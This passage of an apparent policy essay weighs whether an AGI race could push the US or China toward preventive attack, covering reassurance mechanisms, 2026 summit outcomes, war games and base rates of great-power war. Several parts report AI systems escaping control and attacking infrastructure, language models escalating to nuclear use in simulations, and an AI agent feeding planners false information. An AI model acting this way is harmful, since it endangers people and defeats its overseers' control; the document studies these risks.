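Copying could make the United States more likely to attack, even if it made China less likely to do so. An American government that expected China to steal AGI within months would know its monopoly was about to end, which is the situation Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous. Peace would then depend on American restraint, which held throughout the country's nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949.

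### The costs of attacking

War between the United States and China would ruin trade between the world's two largest economies and much of their trade with other countries. That gives business leaders and finance ministers on both sides a reason to argue for caution. But trade did not prevent war in 1914, when Britain was Germany's largest export market, and the United States and China are already restricting trade in the goods that matter most for AI. A government that thought its survival was at stake would probably accept a deep recession.

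Leaders find retaliation harder to accept. Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because their costs are so clear and leaders dislike knowingly taking large risks. He also observes that many rivals hate each other but do not fight, particularly since 1945. Nuclear weapons only partly explain this, but they make the worst outcome easy for any leader to imagine.

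Desperation can overcome this caution. Mueller cites Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 despite being much weaker, and he thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel similarly desperate. Unlike China's leaders today, Japan's did not have to fear nuclear weapons. But they hoped the Americans would settle for a compromise after some early defeats, and a Chinese government could make the same mistake about a limited strike.

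### After a visible breakthrough

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to eliminate the rival's AI programme. Yet they argue that either state might risk nuclear war if the alternative were to let its rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate.

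One precedent is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba. President Kennedy later told an adviser that he had put the chance of war between one in three and even. The crisis shows that a careful leader can run an enormous risk over a shift in power, even when his country has the stronger nuclear forces.

But Kennedy rejected an air strike, partly because his generals could not promise to destroy every missile, and blockaded Cuba instead. The Soviet Union then agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. This precedent suggests that China would be more likely to respond to an American breakthrough by blockading Taiwan than by bombing Memphis. It gives less hope that a deal could end such a crisis, because American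 aircraft could photograph the missiles leaving Cuba, whereas a state that agreed to give up an AGI could keep a copy of the weights that no aircraft would detect.

An intelligence explosion would also have to be evident to the rival, and the leading company might keep it secret. If the company instead announced it to impress investors, Chinese officials might suspect it was exaggerating, at least at first.

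Clear evidence would end disbelief almost immediately, and China's present priorities would then be much less reassuring. There would be less reason to hope that AGI would spread slowly, though armies would still need time to build new weapons. China could still try to copy the technology if it had the chips and American security was poor enough. An AI programme would still be hard to destroy, and the danger of nuclear retaliation would still be a reason to hold back unless leaders believed that AGI was about to remove it.

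Those last two restraints apply most strongly to large, open attacks. Mueller warns that limited or secret attacks may look safer and cheaper, and that a small war can become a big one. After a visible breakthrough, leaders who would never order missile strikes on a nuclear power might still approve sabotage or a partial blockade, believing they could stop before it turned into war.

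## How a leading state could reassure its rivals

A government that expects to be safe after its rival builds AGI has little reason to approve even a small act of sabotage. The leading state would therefore benefit from convincing others that it would not abuse its advantage. The obstacle is the commitment problem, which is that nobody could make the leading state keep its word once it was strong enough to break it.

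In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They are not sure that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that feared it might attack anyway. They argue that restraint is in the United States' own interest, because a preventive war would do the country great harm even if it won.

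A promise from Washington would also have to cover what American companies build. Patell and Guest quote research on Chinese military researchers' reaction to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that plays Go better than any human. The military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Why a promise may not be enough

A penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but trivial to a country that AGI has made many times richer. Its leaders may also change, or may want more power once they can get it. Patell and Guest use a simple model to show how much these problems matter.

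Suppose each side would lose 20 units in a preventive war. If the rival waits instead, an aggressive leading state could use AGI to dominate it, gaining 100 units while the rival loses 100. A restrained state would gain nothing from domination. The rival cannot tell which kind of state it faces.

The leading state could make a public promise and stake its reputation on it. If an aggressive state would gain 100 units by breaking the promise, a penalty of 30 would still leave it 70 ahead, so the penalty would have to reach 100 to restrain it. The damage to its reputation is unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the United States.

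Spending money to prove good intentions works even less well. A restrained state would pay up to 20 units to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 120, because it would also gain 100 from domination afterwards. The aggressive state can therefore match any payment a restrained one would make, so the rival learns nothing. A deposit the state recovers only if it behaves well is more promising because it does not depend on anyone's disapproval, but the deposit too would have to be worth 100 units.

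Even proof that the leading state is restrained today might not be enough to reassure a rival. In this example, the rival attacks if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that the state will turn aggressive later, because 0.2 × 100 = 20. In the model, a preventive war always succeeds. If it had an even chance of success, the threshold would rise to 40 percent, so rivals would not need to trust a state as much if its AI industry were hard to destroy.

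### Diplomacy, laws and limits on AI

Regular diplomacy is the easiest measure to take. A rival that hears American officials give the same assurances for years has some evidence of what they want, and it would notice if the assurances changed. American officials would also learn whether the rival believed them. But officials who meant to deceive would say the same things, so Patell and Guest value talks mainly as a way to negotiate and monitor stronger commitments.

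AI developers write model specifications, documents that set out how they want their systems to behave. These could include a rule against helping to violate other countries' sovereignty. If the specification were public, a foreign government could read the rule and would see if someone removed it. The rule would be a useful signal but a poor guarantee of the model's behavior, because training does not reliably make a model follow its specification, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo much of that training.

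Special hardware could instead limit what an AI can do, though engineers might need several years to develop it. An AI without any obviously threatening skills might still be good at research, and its discoveries could lead to new weapons. The rival would also want proof that no secret data centre was running an unrestricted model, and that the restricted AI would not help build an unrestricted successor. Making the limits permanent would create another danger, because people might then be unable to correct an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong.

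Other measures would affect the people who might order an attack. A president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand a larger say in any decision to strike first, so that a president who ignored it would suffer politically. A law giving Congress that say would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an attack using AI, which could involve no troops and end within hours. A president could also get around Congress by using covert action, which the law sometimes allows the White House to disclose to only eight members. A rival would also know that officials leave and that Congress can repeal its own laws.

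### Stronger guarantees

Patell and Guest also consider three more speculative mechanisms. The first is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But a state with AGI might be able to replace the chips easily or take them back by force, and keeping them abroad could make it easier for spies to steal the models running on them.

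Active shields are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. They would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the American arsenal and inspectors could check that nobody was building ordinary weapons to replace them. Both sides would also have reason to try to fool the sensors that detect an attack. A missile that disables itself on entering the rival's airspace would be simpler, because it would only have to track its own location.

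Automatic degradation would punish the United States for striking first, perhaps by cutting power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The sanctions returned in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise them, so even an automatic penalty can depend on governments to enforce it. A mechanism that physically disabled American forces would avoid that problem, but it would also give an enemy a reason to fake evidence of an American attack.

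Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today. In the hardest case, rivals are very confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it against them. Patell and Guest conclude that it would then be difficult to make a believable commitment, though it might be possible with a large policy effort and technical breakthroughs.

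They are more hopeful about reassurance if rivals are still unsure what AGI will bring. Suppose a rival sees a 60 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then abuse it. The combined chance of domination is about 22 percent, just above the 20 percent threshold in the earlier example. If modest reassurance lowered the last figure to 50 percent, the total would fall to 18 percent and the rival would hold back. But if a visible breakthrough then made the first two certain, the total would jump to 50 percent. The United States would therefore do better to start reassuring rivals before a breakthrough, even though the need would be less obvious then.

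### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller presents reassurance as one of three ways to avert an attack, along with protecting the AI industry and threatening retaliation.

| Approach | Typical measures | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | Harden, hide or duplicate important sites | High, mostly in advance, and may slow AI progress | An attacker can choose whatever remains exposed |
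| Threaten | Promise to retaliate | Lower for a state that already has strong forces, until it has to act | An attacker may doubt the threat or expect to stay anonymous |
| Reassure | Share technology, allow scrutiny or leave some sites vulnerable | May strengthen the rival or help it attack | Suspicion fades slowly, and the leader can withdraw the benefits |

Protection is also less effective against attacks that carry little risk and are easy to repeat. A government might not risk a missile strike with a 5 percent chance of success, but its hackers could make an attempt with the same odds every week. Mueller notes that a state could protect itself by attacking the rival's offensive forces first, though this could start the war it wanted to avoid.

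A precise red line makes a threat of retaliation more believable, but it also shows the rival how far it can safely go. Rewards work best when they continue for as long as the rival behaves well, because one large reward given in advance leaves it no reason to keep its side of the bargain.

No state can fully use all three approaches at once. The vulnerable data centres that supporters of MAIM want might reassure China, but they would also make an attack easier. Mueller therefore favours measures that barely weaken the other approaches, such as backup sites and better ways to trace an attack. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military power, though he admits that AI companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate it.

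Frelinger and Mueller develop the protective approach into a strategy they call AGI Rideout. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' fast-changing AI weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Its priority would be to avoid disaster however the race went, and to leave later leaders as many options as possible. The strategy draws on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

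This seems a sensible precaution, since much of it would be useful even if nobody built AGI soon. It would make a Chinese attack less likely to succeed but would do less to reassure a Chinese government that feared what the United States would do with AGI.

Michael Mazarr addresses that fear more directly in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate the other. He would support these promises with better intelligence, enough investment to keep the United States from falling far behind, and, most importantly, greater resilience. The resilience measures include dispersed data centres and stronger infrastructure and disaster recovery. He calls the result Resilient Equilibrium.

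Mazarr wants resilience to do what secure nuclear forces did in the Cold War, which was to leave each side able to retaliate after any attack. He also expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no state could dominate the rest at a single moment. Terrorists using AI, or systems that escaped control, would then be more urgent dangers, and neither side could remove them by bombing the other's data centres.

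The weak point in Mazarr's argument is his assumption that change will be gradual. He wrote in February 2026, nine months before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Faster progress can still come in small steps, but it gives states less time to earn trust by keeping their promises. American investment meant only to keep up could also look to China like an attempt to pull ahead.

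### When openness helps and when it alarms

Some forms of reassurance let the rival see more, which can prevent an attack or provoke one, depending partly on what the rival already believes. Suppose the rival's estimates are well calibrated, and it will attack if it is more than 50 percent sure that the leading state is about to gain a decisive advantage. If it is 60 percent sure, it will attack unless an inspection changes its mind. An accurate inspection would show that no such advantage is imminent in 40 percent of these cases, preventing the war. If the rival is only 40 percent sure, it would hold back without an inspection, but an accurate one would confirm that the advantage is imminent in 40 percent of cases and lead it to attack.

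Openness is most useful with a rival that is already alarmed. Chinese leaders do not yet seem to regard the AI race as a matter of survival, so a full demonstration of America's best unreleased models might frighten them more than it reassured them. It could also help China build similar models. The United States could more safely begin by showing how it controls its AI, including who may use it and for what.

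New rules on AI weapons could alarm rivals instead of reassuring them. Patell and Guest suggest stricter congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, but warn that it could lead foreign governments to think such weapons were close. They see a similar risk in rewriting the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Both changes would probably cause less alarm if the government made them early, as routine policy, than if it rushed them through after a breakthrough.

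### American and Chinese talks in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and AI was on the agenda each time. The two governments put some of the results in writing and announced others orally.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI or crisis communication | How the governments recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A dialogue on AI between the two governments | A Chinese spokesman confirmed it at a press briefing |
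| Washington, September | The AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments published almost the same wording |
| Washington, September | A memorandum on military crisis communication | China published an intention to conclude one |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Trump gave no details |
| Shenzhen, November | People to be involved in military decisions that use AI | The American treasury secretary announced it on television |

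The May agreement was only to talk. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, described it in general terms. An analysis from Fudan University cites a Reuters report that the two countries' trade negotiators were now the main coordinators on AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations in September. The trade teams meet often, which helps keep the talks going. But they also bargain over tariffs and export controls, and they are not the officials who would detect or order an attack.

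The September texts from the White House and China are the firmest result. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents, though the White House text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The wording does not specify what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two armed forces agreed to conclude their memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

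The incident channel could prevent some false alarms. If a Chinese training run failed and engineers suspected sabotage, Beijing could ask Washington about it before retaliating. American officials would deny sabotage whether or not it had happened, so the channel would probably help most with accidents that both sides wanted to contain, such as an AI agent breaking into foreign networks without orders.

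After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The agreement might reduce the danger of automated systems escalating a crisis, but it would not rule out a preventive attack, since people would presumably be the ones to order it.

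The published commitments on AI don't include the promise Mazarr wants, that neither country will attack the other's AI programme, and they don't limit what either could do with AGI. The United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the November meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Mueller expects foreign governments to believe actions over words when the two conflict. Chinese officials could reasonably take the restrictions as better evidence of American intentions than what Trump told Xi in Shenzhen.

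## War games about crises near AGI

No government has yet had to choose between trusting and attacking a rival that was about to build AGI, so researchers study how people might reason about that choice by asking them to play leaders in an invented crisis. The organisers write a scenario and give each player or team a role. The players decide what to do, and an umpire, often called a facilitator, works out the consequences and describes the new situation at the start of the next turn. Unlike Root's mathematical games, where the best move follows from the payoffs, war games let people misread the situation, change their minds or propose something the designers never thought of.

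### One game from start to finish

RAND's "Day After AGI" games are short and simple. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes one that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. Each time, 11 to 14 people played the president's most senior national security advisers. The facilitator played the national security adviser and chaired the meeting. Players needed no preparation, and a game took about two hours.

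In the first turn, an expert tells the players that a huge cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a response to the president.

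In all four runs, the players argued about who was behind the attack. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should respond forcefully enough to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted China to join a coalition against them. If an AI had escaped control, they would need China's help immediately to shut down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so some players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres. Uncertainty about further attacks made players more willing to act aggressively.

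In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread worldwide and have begun to take over factories. The players choose again and look back at their first recommendations, and any who had wanted to confront China now need its cooperation.

Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts compare the notes from all the runs. They look for judgements that the players' advice depended on, and for abilities and plans that the players wished they had. They do not try to measure how likely war would be, and they could not do so from this game. RAND writes both turns in advance, so the AI agents turn out to be guilty even if the players have just recommended a move against China. Nobody plays China, so the players don't find out how it would have responded.

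### How RAND's players responded to a Chinese breakthrough

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another scenario, which is closer to the usual case for preventive attack. Players first learn from American intelligence that China has started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. They then hear that a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and wants the government's support.

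The players did not know whether to believe either claim. They often recommended investing in American AI and relaxing energy regulations, and they considered giving companies access to classified data. They disagreed most about China. Those who feared falling behind China more than they feared AI itself wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who worried more about AI's dangers were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players' willingness to consider options that might destabilise relations with China also depended on how large and lasting they thought the first state's advantage would be.

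This agrees well with Fearon's model, in which the size of the expected shift in power drives the decision. But the agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because many people who work on national security learned to think about rivals in roughly these terms, and the players may have been applying what they had learned.

In RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, from a March 2026 report, China has an advantage in AI-enabled cyber operations, and players favoured an aggressive response. "Aggressive" describes a wide range of responses in these games, including a crash programme to catch up, which is far less extreme than bombing a data centre.

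Most of RAND's other games are about different dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants on a pandemic that begins when someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI. The newest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), covers 26 games about economic disruption.

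### Intelligence Rising

The best record of players attacking one another over AI comes from the game Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, usually split into four teams representing the American government, the Chinese government and a technology company from each country.

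Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two actions of almost any kind and divides its research effort between making AI more capable and making it safer. It may keep either decision secret. The teams choose without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves at once. Each team has scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power, and dice settle many of the contests. If a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, which is roughly AGI, a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe.

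In "quite a few games", the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it. For example, China and its partner company might launch a cyber operation against Alphabet, Google's parent company, to halt its project or steal the results. Players seldom relied on military force until near the end, and when they used it earlier, it was mostly over Taiwan. In about a third of the most recent games, the Chinese team invaded the island, mainly to get control of its chip factories. The invasions slowed Western companies but did not stop them. In a few games, somebody used nuclear weapons.

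Players stole model weights or research secrets in nearly every game. Surprisingly often, one side led in AI while the other led in cyber power, and a successful theft late in the game could overturn the race in a single turn. The facilitators found that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up armies, perhaps because teams could do it in secret. Players also seemed to feel that cyberattacks broke fewer rules than military attacks.

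Agreements to slow down or to build AGI together were rare. When teams did make one, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one important team cheated. Agreements worked better when the teams had built up trust and inspections over several turns than when they negotiated in a hurry at the end. The facilitators came to think that a promise to respect other countries' independence after AGI was critical, because without one the losing side felt justified in attacking. Patell and Guest recommend this kind of reassurance, though the games suggest that it might fail if it comes late.

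No team ever delayed deploying its AGI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game and many players knew a lot about the dangers. The game's rules may explain much of this. Teams often reached AGI on the last turn, when players had little reason to wait because the game was about to end, whereas a real president would expect to live with the consequences.

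### AI 2027 and its successor

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say that war games, trends in AI progress and comments from experts helped them write the scenario in *AI 2027*. They have not given a tally of how the games ended, so the scenario is a poor guide to how often players went to war. They also wrote two endings from roughly the same starting point, but these are not two outcomes of a game.

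Tabletop exercises also informed the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's AI hardware. This threat of force would support a deal to slow down.

### What changed the players' choices

The games are too different to combine into an overall rate of attack. RAND publishes the themes of its discussions rather than counts of what players recommended, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly use phrases such as "quite a few" instead of numbers. The table shows what can be compared.

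| Game | Sabotage or attack | Racing | Deals | What changed players' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | A forceful response if China was to blame | Not part of the scenario | Cooperation with China if an AI or terrorists were to blame | Who they thought was responsible |
| Two Moonshots | Some wanted to counter China's progress | Many wanted to help American companies | Some wanted an understanding with China | Belief in a lasting first-mover advantage, and fear of AI itself |
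| Intelligence Rising | Common near the end, often by cyber means | In nearly every game | Rare and often broken | Who was ahead, and whether the losing side expected to keep its independence |

None of these games can prove that one factor caused a choice, because their designers did not run otherwise identical games with only that factor changed. An experiment on nuclear crises did make such a comparison. It put 580 players into 115 teams and varied only whether each side's nuclear command system had a cyber weakness and whether the other side could exploit it. Teams took the greatest risks when they were overconfident because they had a way into the enemy's system, not when they feared a weakness in their own. If the same is true of AGI, the leading state may be more dangerous than the frightened follower, as Burdette and Demelash also expect.

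*Algorithmic Stability*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, urges caution about how much AI matters in crises. It argues that claims that AI makes crises less stable rest largely on illustrative games, which are designed to give people a new perspective rather than to test strategies. CSIS ran its own crisis games, which varied what players knew about a nuclear rival's AI, and saw no clear effect on the strategies they chose. But the AI in those games was far short of AGI, so the players had no reason to fear permanent defeat.

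### When language models play the leaders

Some researchers replace the human players with language models so they can run a crisis many times cheaply. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. In a February 2026 study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, newer models used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all of 21 games.

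Results like these produced headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) criticises both the headlines and the experiments behind them. Other games have had the opposite result. According to *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (George Mason University's National Security Institute, 2024), a human security council used diplomacy mainly to set red lines for China, while an AI council facing the same crisis emphasised high-level talks to reduce tension. The humans also used international law mainly to justify more aggressive tactics, whereas the AI council looked into legal remedies after an attack on an American satellite.

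In a larger comparison, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and several models. The models' broad responses matched the experts', but their particular actions differed. The results also depended on which model the researchers used and on whether it decided for a team directly or first simulated a conversation among the players, so they are weak evidence of what a government would do.

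League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players lead two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute, and concluded that nobody yet knows why models escalate. A model might have learned to escalate from novels and histories in its training data. It might also be responding to the wording of its instructions, or to a list of possible moves that are mostly military.

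The problem gets worse if a model is also the umpire, because its language then determines both what a player attempts and what happens next. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists escalation through such rulings and a failure of strategic imagination among five ways these games can go wrong. Matlin argues that the games should not influence policy unless outsiders can check the evidence that the models are safe for that use, and that for now researchers should use them to test the models themselves. Such tests are worth running because officials who take advice from AI in a crisis need to know how it behaves, and an analyst's chatbot has already helped create a false alarm about a Chinese ship.

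Models can also make inventive opponents. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent playing China first disrupted the contractors that move American military supplies. It then attacked the undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, to give American planners false information. Those responsible for that software have reason to take the attack seriously, whether or not a Chinese officer would choose it.

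In a follow-up to Azure Dragon, an exercise about Taiwan with human players, the Heritage Foundation trained a language model on the exercise's data. It then used the model to test and support its theory that a limited nuclear war over Taiwan would not automatically become an all-out one. The result is hard to interpret because a model trained on one group's discussion will tend to repeat that group's assumptions, so its output adds little evidence beyond the group's own views.

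### How far to trust the human games

Players do not suffer the consequences of their decisions, which probably makes them bolder than real leaders. Kennedy rejected an air strike on Cuba, but a player might order one to see what happens. Officials who do not want to look reckless in front of colleagues might instead play more cautiously than real leaders, though that seems less likely to matter in a game with a prize for winning.

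The lack of Chinese players is a more serious problem for this subject. Of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States, 7 elsewhere in Europe or in Singapore, and 8 online. Players came mainly from Europe and the United States, and many were less comfortable playing China than playing Western governments or companies. They usually portrayed Beijing as consistent and careful about AI safety, which may be right but isn't evidence of what Chinese leaders think. RAND's two scenarios about crises with China have only American roles.

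The players were also unusual among Westerners. At least 39 of the 43 groups included people working, or training to work, on AI or its governance, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe. RAND invited more officials, but only 17 of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts. In one run, 9 of the 12 players were junior analysts.

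Game designers build their own beliefs into the rules. In Intelligence Rising, unregulated companies race ahead and create problems that governments must deal with, so unsurprisingly, governments in the game usually react too late. China can also sometimes restart Taiwan's captured chip factories, which probably makes an invasion more attractive than it would be in reality. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote up what they remembered. They had filled in a record after only 17 of the games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit most of these weaknesses, which still make the count of "quite a few" attacks very uncertain.

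Nobody can tell how typical the published results are, because RAND's public reports cover only some of its games. Rich Girven, who works on the games, said RAND had run 52 of them by October 2025, using nine scenarios. RAND now says it has run hundreds. The funders of its AGI centre include philanthropists worried about AI, such as Jaan Tallinn. RAND says donors do not influence its findings, but they can still affect which crises its researchers have the money to study.

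In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) criticizes AI companies' internal exercises about a major cyberattack, comparing them to thirty years of warnings about cyber disaster. He argues that such scenarios treat the catastrophe as inevitable, and that the press then treats the scenarios as evidence of the threat. Games about AGI carry this danger too. A headline saying that officials chose to confront China in a simulation could persuade readers in Beijing that Washington was planning to do so.

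### Finding missing plans

Girven describes the aim of RAND's games as "not prediction but preparedness", and the games are much better suited to preparedness than to prediction. A single group of players can discover that the government lacks a plan, even if the players are a poor sample of the world's leaders. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted to shut down the most dangerous robots and vehicles but did not know which these were, whether the government could switch them off, or how a shutdown would affect the economy. They had no list of the infrastructure most in need of protection. They also thought the government would need AI companies' help to work out where a hostile AI had come from.

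European officials ran into similar trouble. For *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) held three sessions, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the exercises, international negotiations were too slow for the crisis, and governments had to rely on whatever the AI developer chose to tell them. That would matter a great deal if a rival demanded proof within days that a company was not about to gain a decisive advantage.

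Games also reveal disagreements that players did not know they had. The players in Two Moonshots could not agree on what to do about China, partly because they meant different things by AGI. It would be better for officials to discover such disagreements in a two-hour exercise than during a real emergency, and the exercise Stokes wants on stopping China could at least reveal them.

Playing such a game with Chinese officials would be even more useful. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that experts from both countries have urged their governments to prepare for an AI that interferes with nuclear command or launches a military cyber operation. In either case, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. A joint game could show who would answer a call on the two countries' new channel for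 AI incidents, and what that person would need to hear to believe the attack was an accident.

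## Estimates of the chance of great-power war

War games are a poor guide to how likely a war is, so people who estimate the chance of one usually start by counting past wars. That count is open to dispute. According to World Politics Review, no two great powers have fought each other in a war since 1945. But Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and Soviet pilots secretly took part. The claim is true only if China was not yet a great power and the Soviet role was too small to count.

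Longer periods give higher rates. Great powers fought each other in the Crimean War, in Italy in 1859, in Prussia's wars against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, and in the two world wars. With Korea, that makes seven wars since 1815, or about three per century. Stephen Clare's *Great power conflict*, written for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a rate of about two per century over the past 500 years. Clare probably uses a narrower definition, since great powers fought each other more often before 1815.

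| Period and definition | Wars | Risk per year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 1815, counting Korea | 7 in 211 years | 3.3% | 29% |
| Past 500 years, Clare's count | 2 per century | 2% | 18% |
| Since 1945, counting Korea | 1 in 81 years | 1.2% | 12% |
| Since 1945, not counting Korea | 0 in 81 years | 0% | 0% |

The zero in the last row is too low. Even if the risk had been 4 percent a year since the Korean War ended, there would have been about a 5 percent chance of reaching 2026 without another great-power war.

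### Is the long peace a trend or luck?

Historians often call the period since 1945 the long peace. At Clare's rate of 2 percent a year, the chance of 80 years without a great-power war is about 20 percent. The long peace is therefore some evidence that the risk has fallen, but not very strong evidence.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested whether luck could explain the long peace after 1945. He kept the dates of the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, but gave each war a death toll drawn at random from the real ones. In these simulated histories, wars have no tendency to become smaller after 1945. Even so, about 62 percent of the histories contained a period at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003, when only five very deadly wars began. Clauset found that the peace would have to last about another century before anyone could confidently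 rule out luck by this test. He told Nautilus that it might take less time with a model that included who was fighting and why.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports that he found new conflicts became less frequent when the Cold War ended, but saw no long-term decline in how often wars start or how deadly they are. He estimated that if states continue to fight 50 wars a century, there is a 13 percent chance that at least one of the next century's wars will kill more than 1 percent of humanity in battle. He also found that international orders, such as the Western one, keep the peace among their own members but make war with rival orders more likely, which is discouraging for relations between the United States and China.

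Other researchers do find a change. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, searched for shifts in the pattern of deaths without choosing the dates beforehand. They found shifts in the 1830s and around 1910, 1950 and 1994. This is better evidence of a change than a simple trend line. But the world wars fall between the 1910 and 1950 shifts, so those violent decades may have been the unusual period.

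Part of the dispute is about how to measure a war. *On the decline of war* counts battle deaths per 100,000 of the world's population, because Spagat and van Weezel want to know how likely a random person is to die in battle. They found a decline with this measure for some definitions of a large war. Clauset objects that the world's population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always makes war appear to decline. He says that dividing this way amounts to assuming a war in Yemen would become deadlier if Canada's population doubled.

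Both sides rely on data that are too broad for the question of war over AGI. Clauset's 95 wars include the one between El Salvador and Honduras in 1969, which lasted about four days and is little guide to how nuclear powers behave. The better reason to think the risk has fallen is that nuclear weapons have made great-power war so destructive. Tests on wars between all kinds of states could easily miss an effect on a handful of them.

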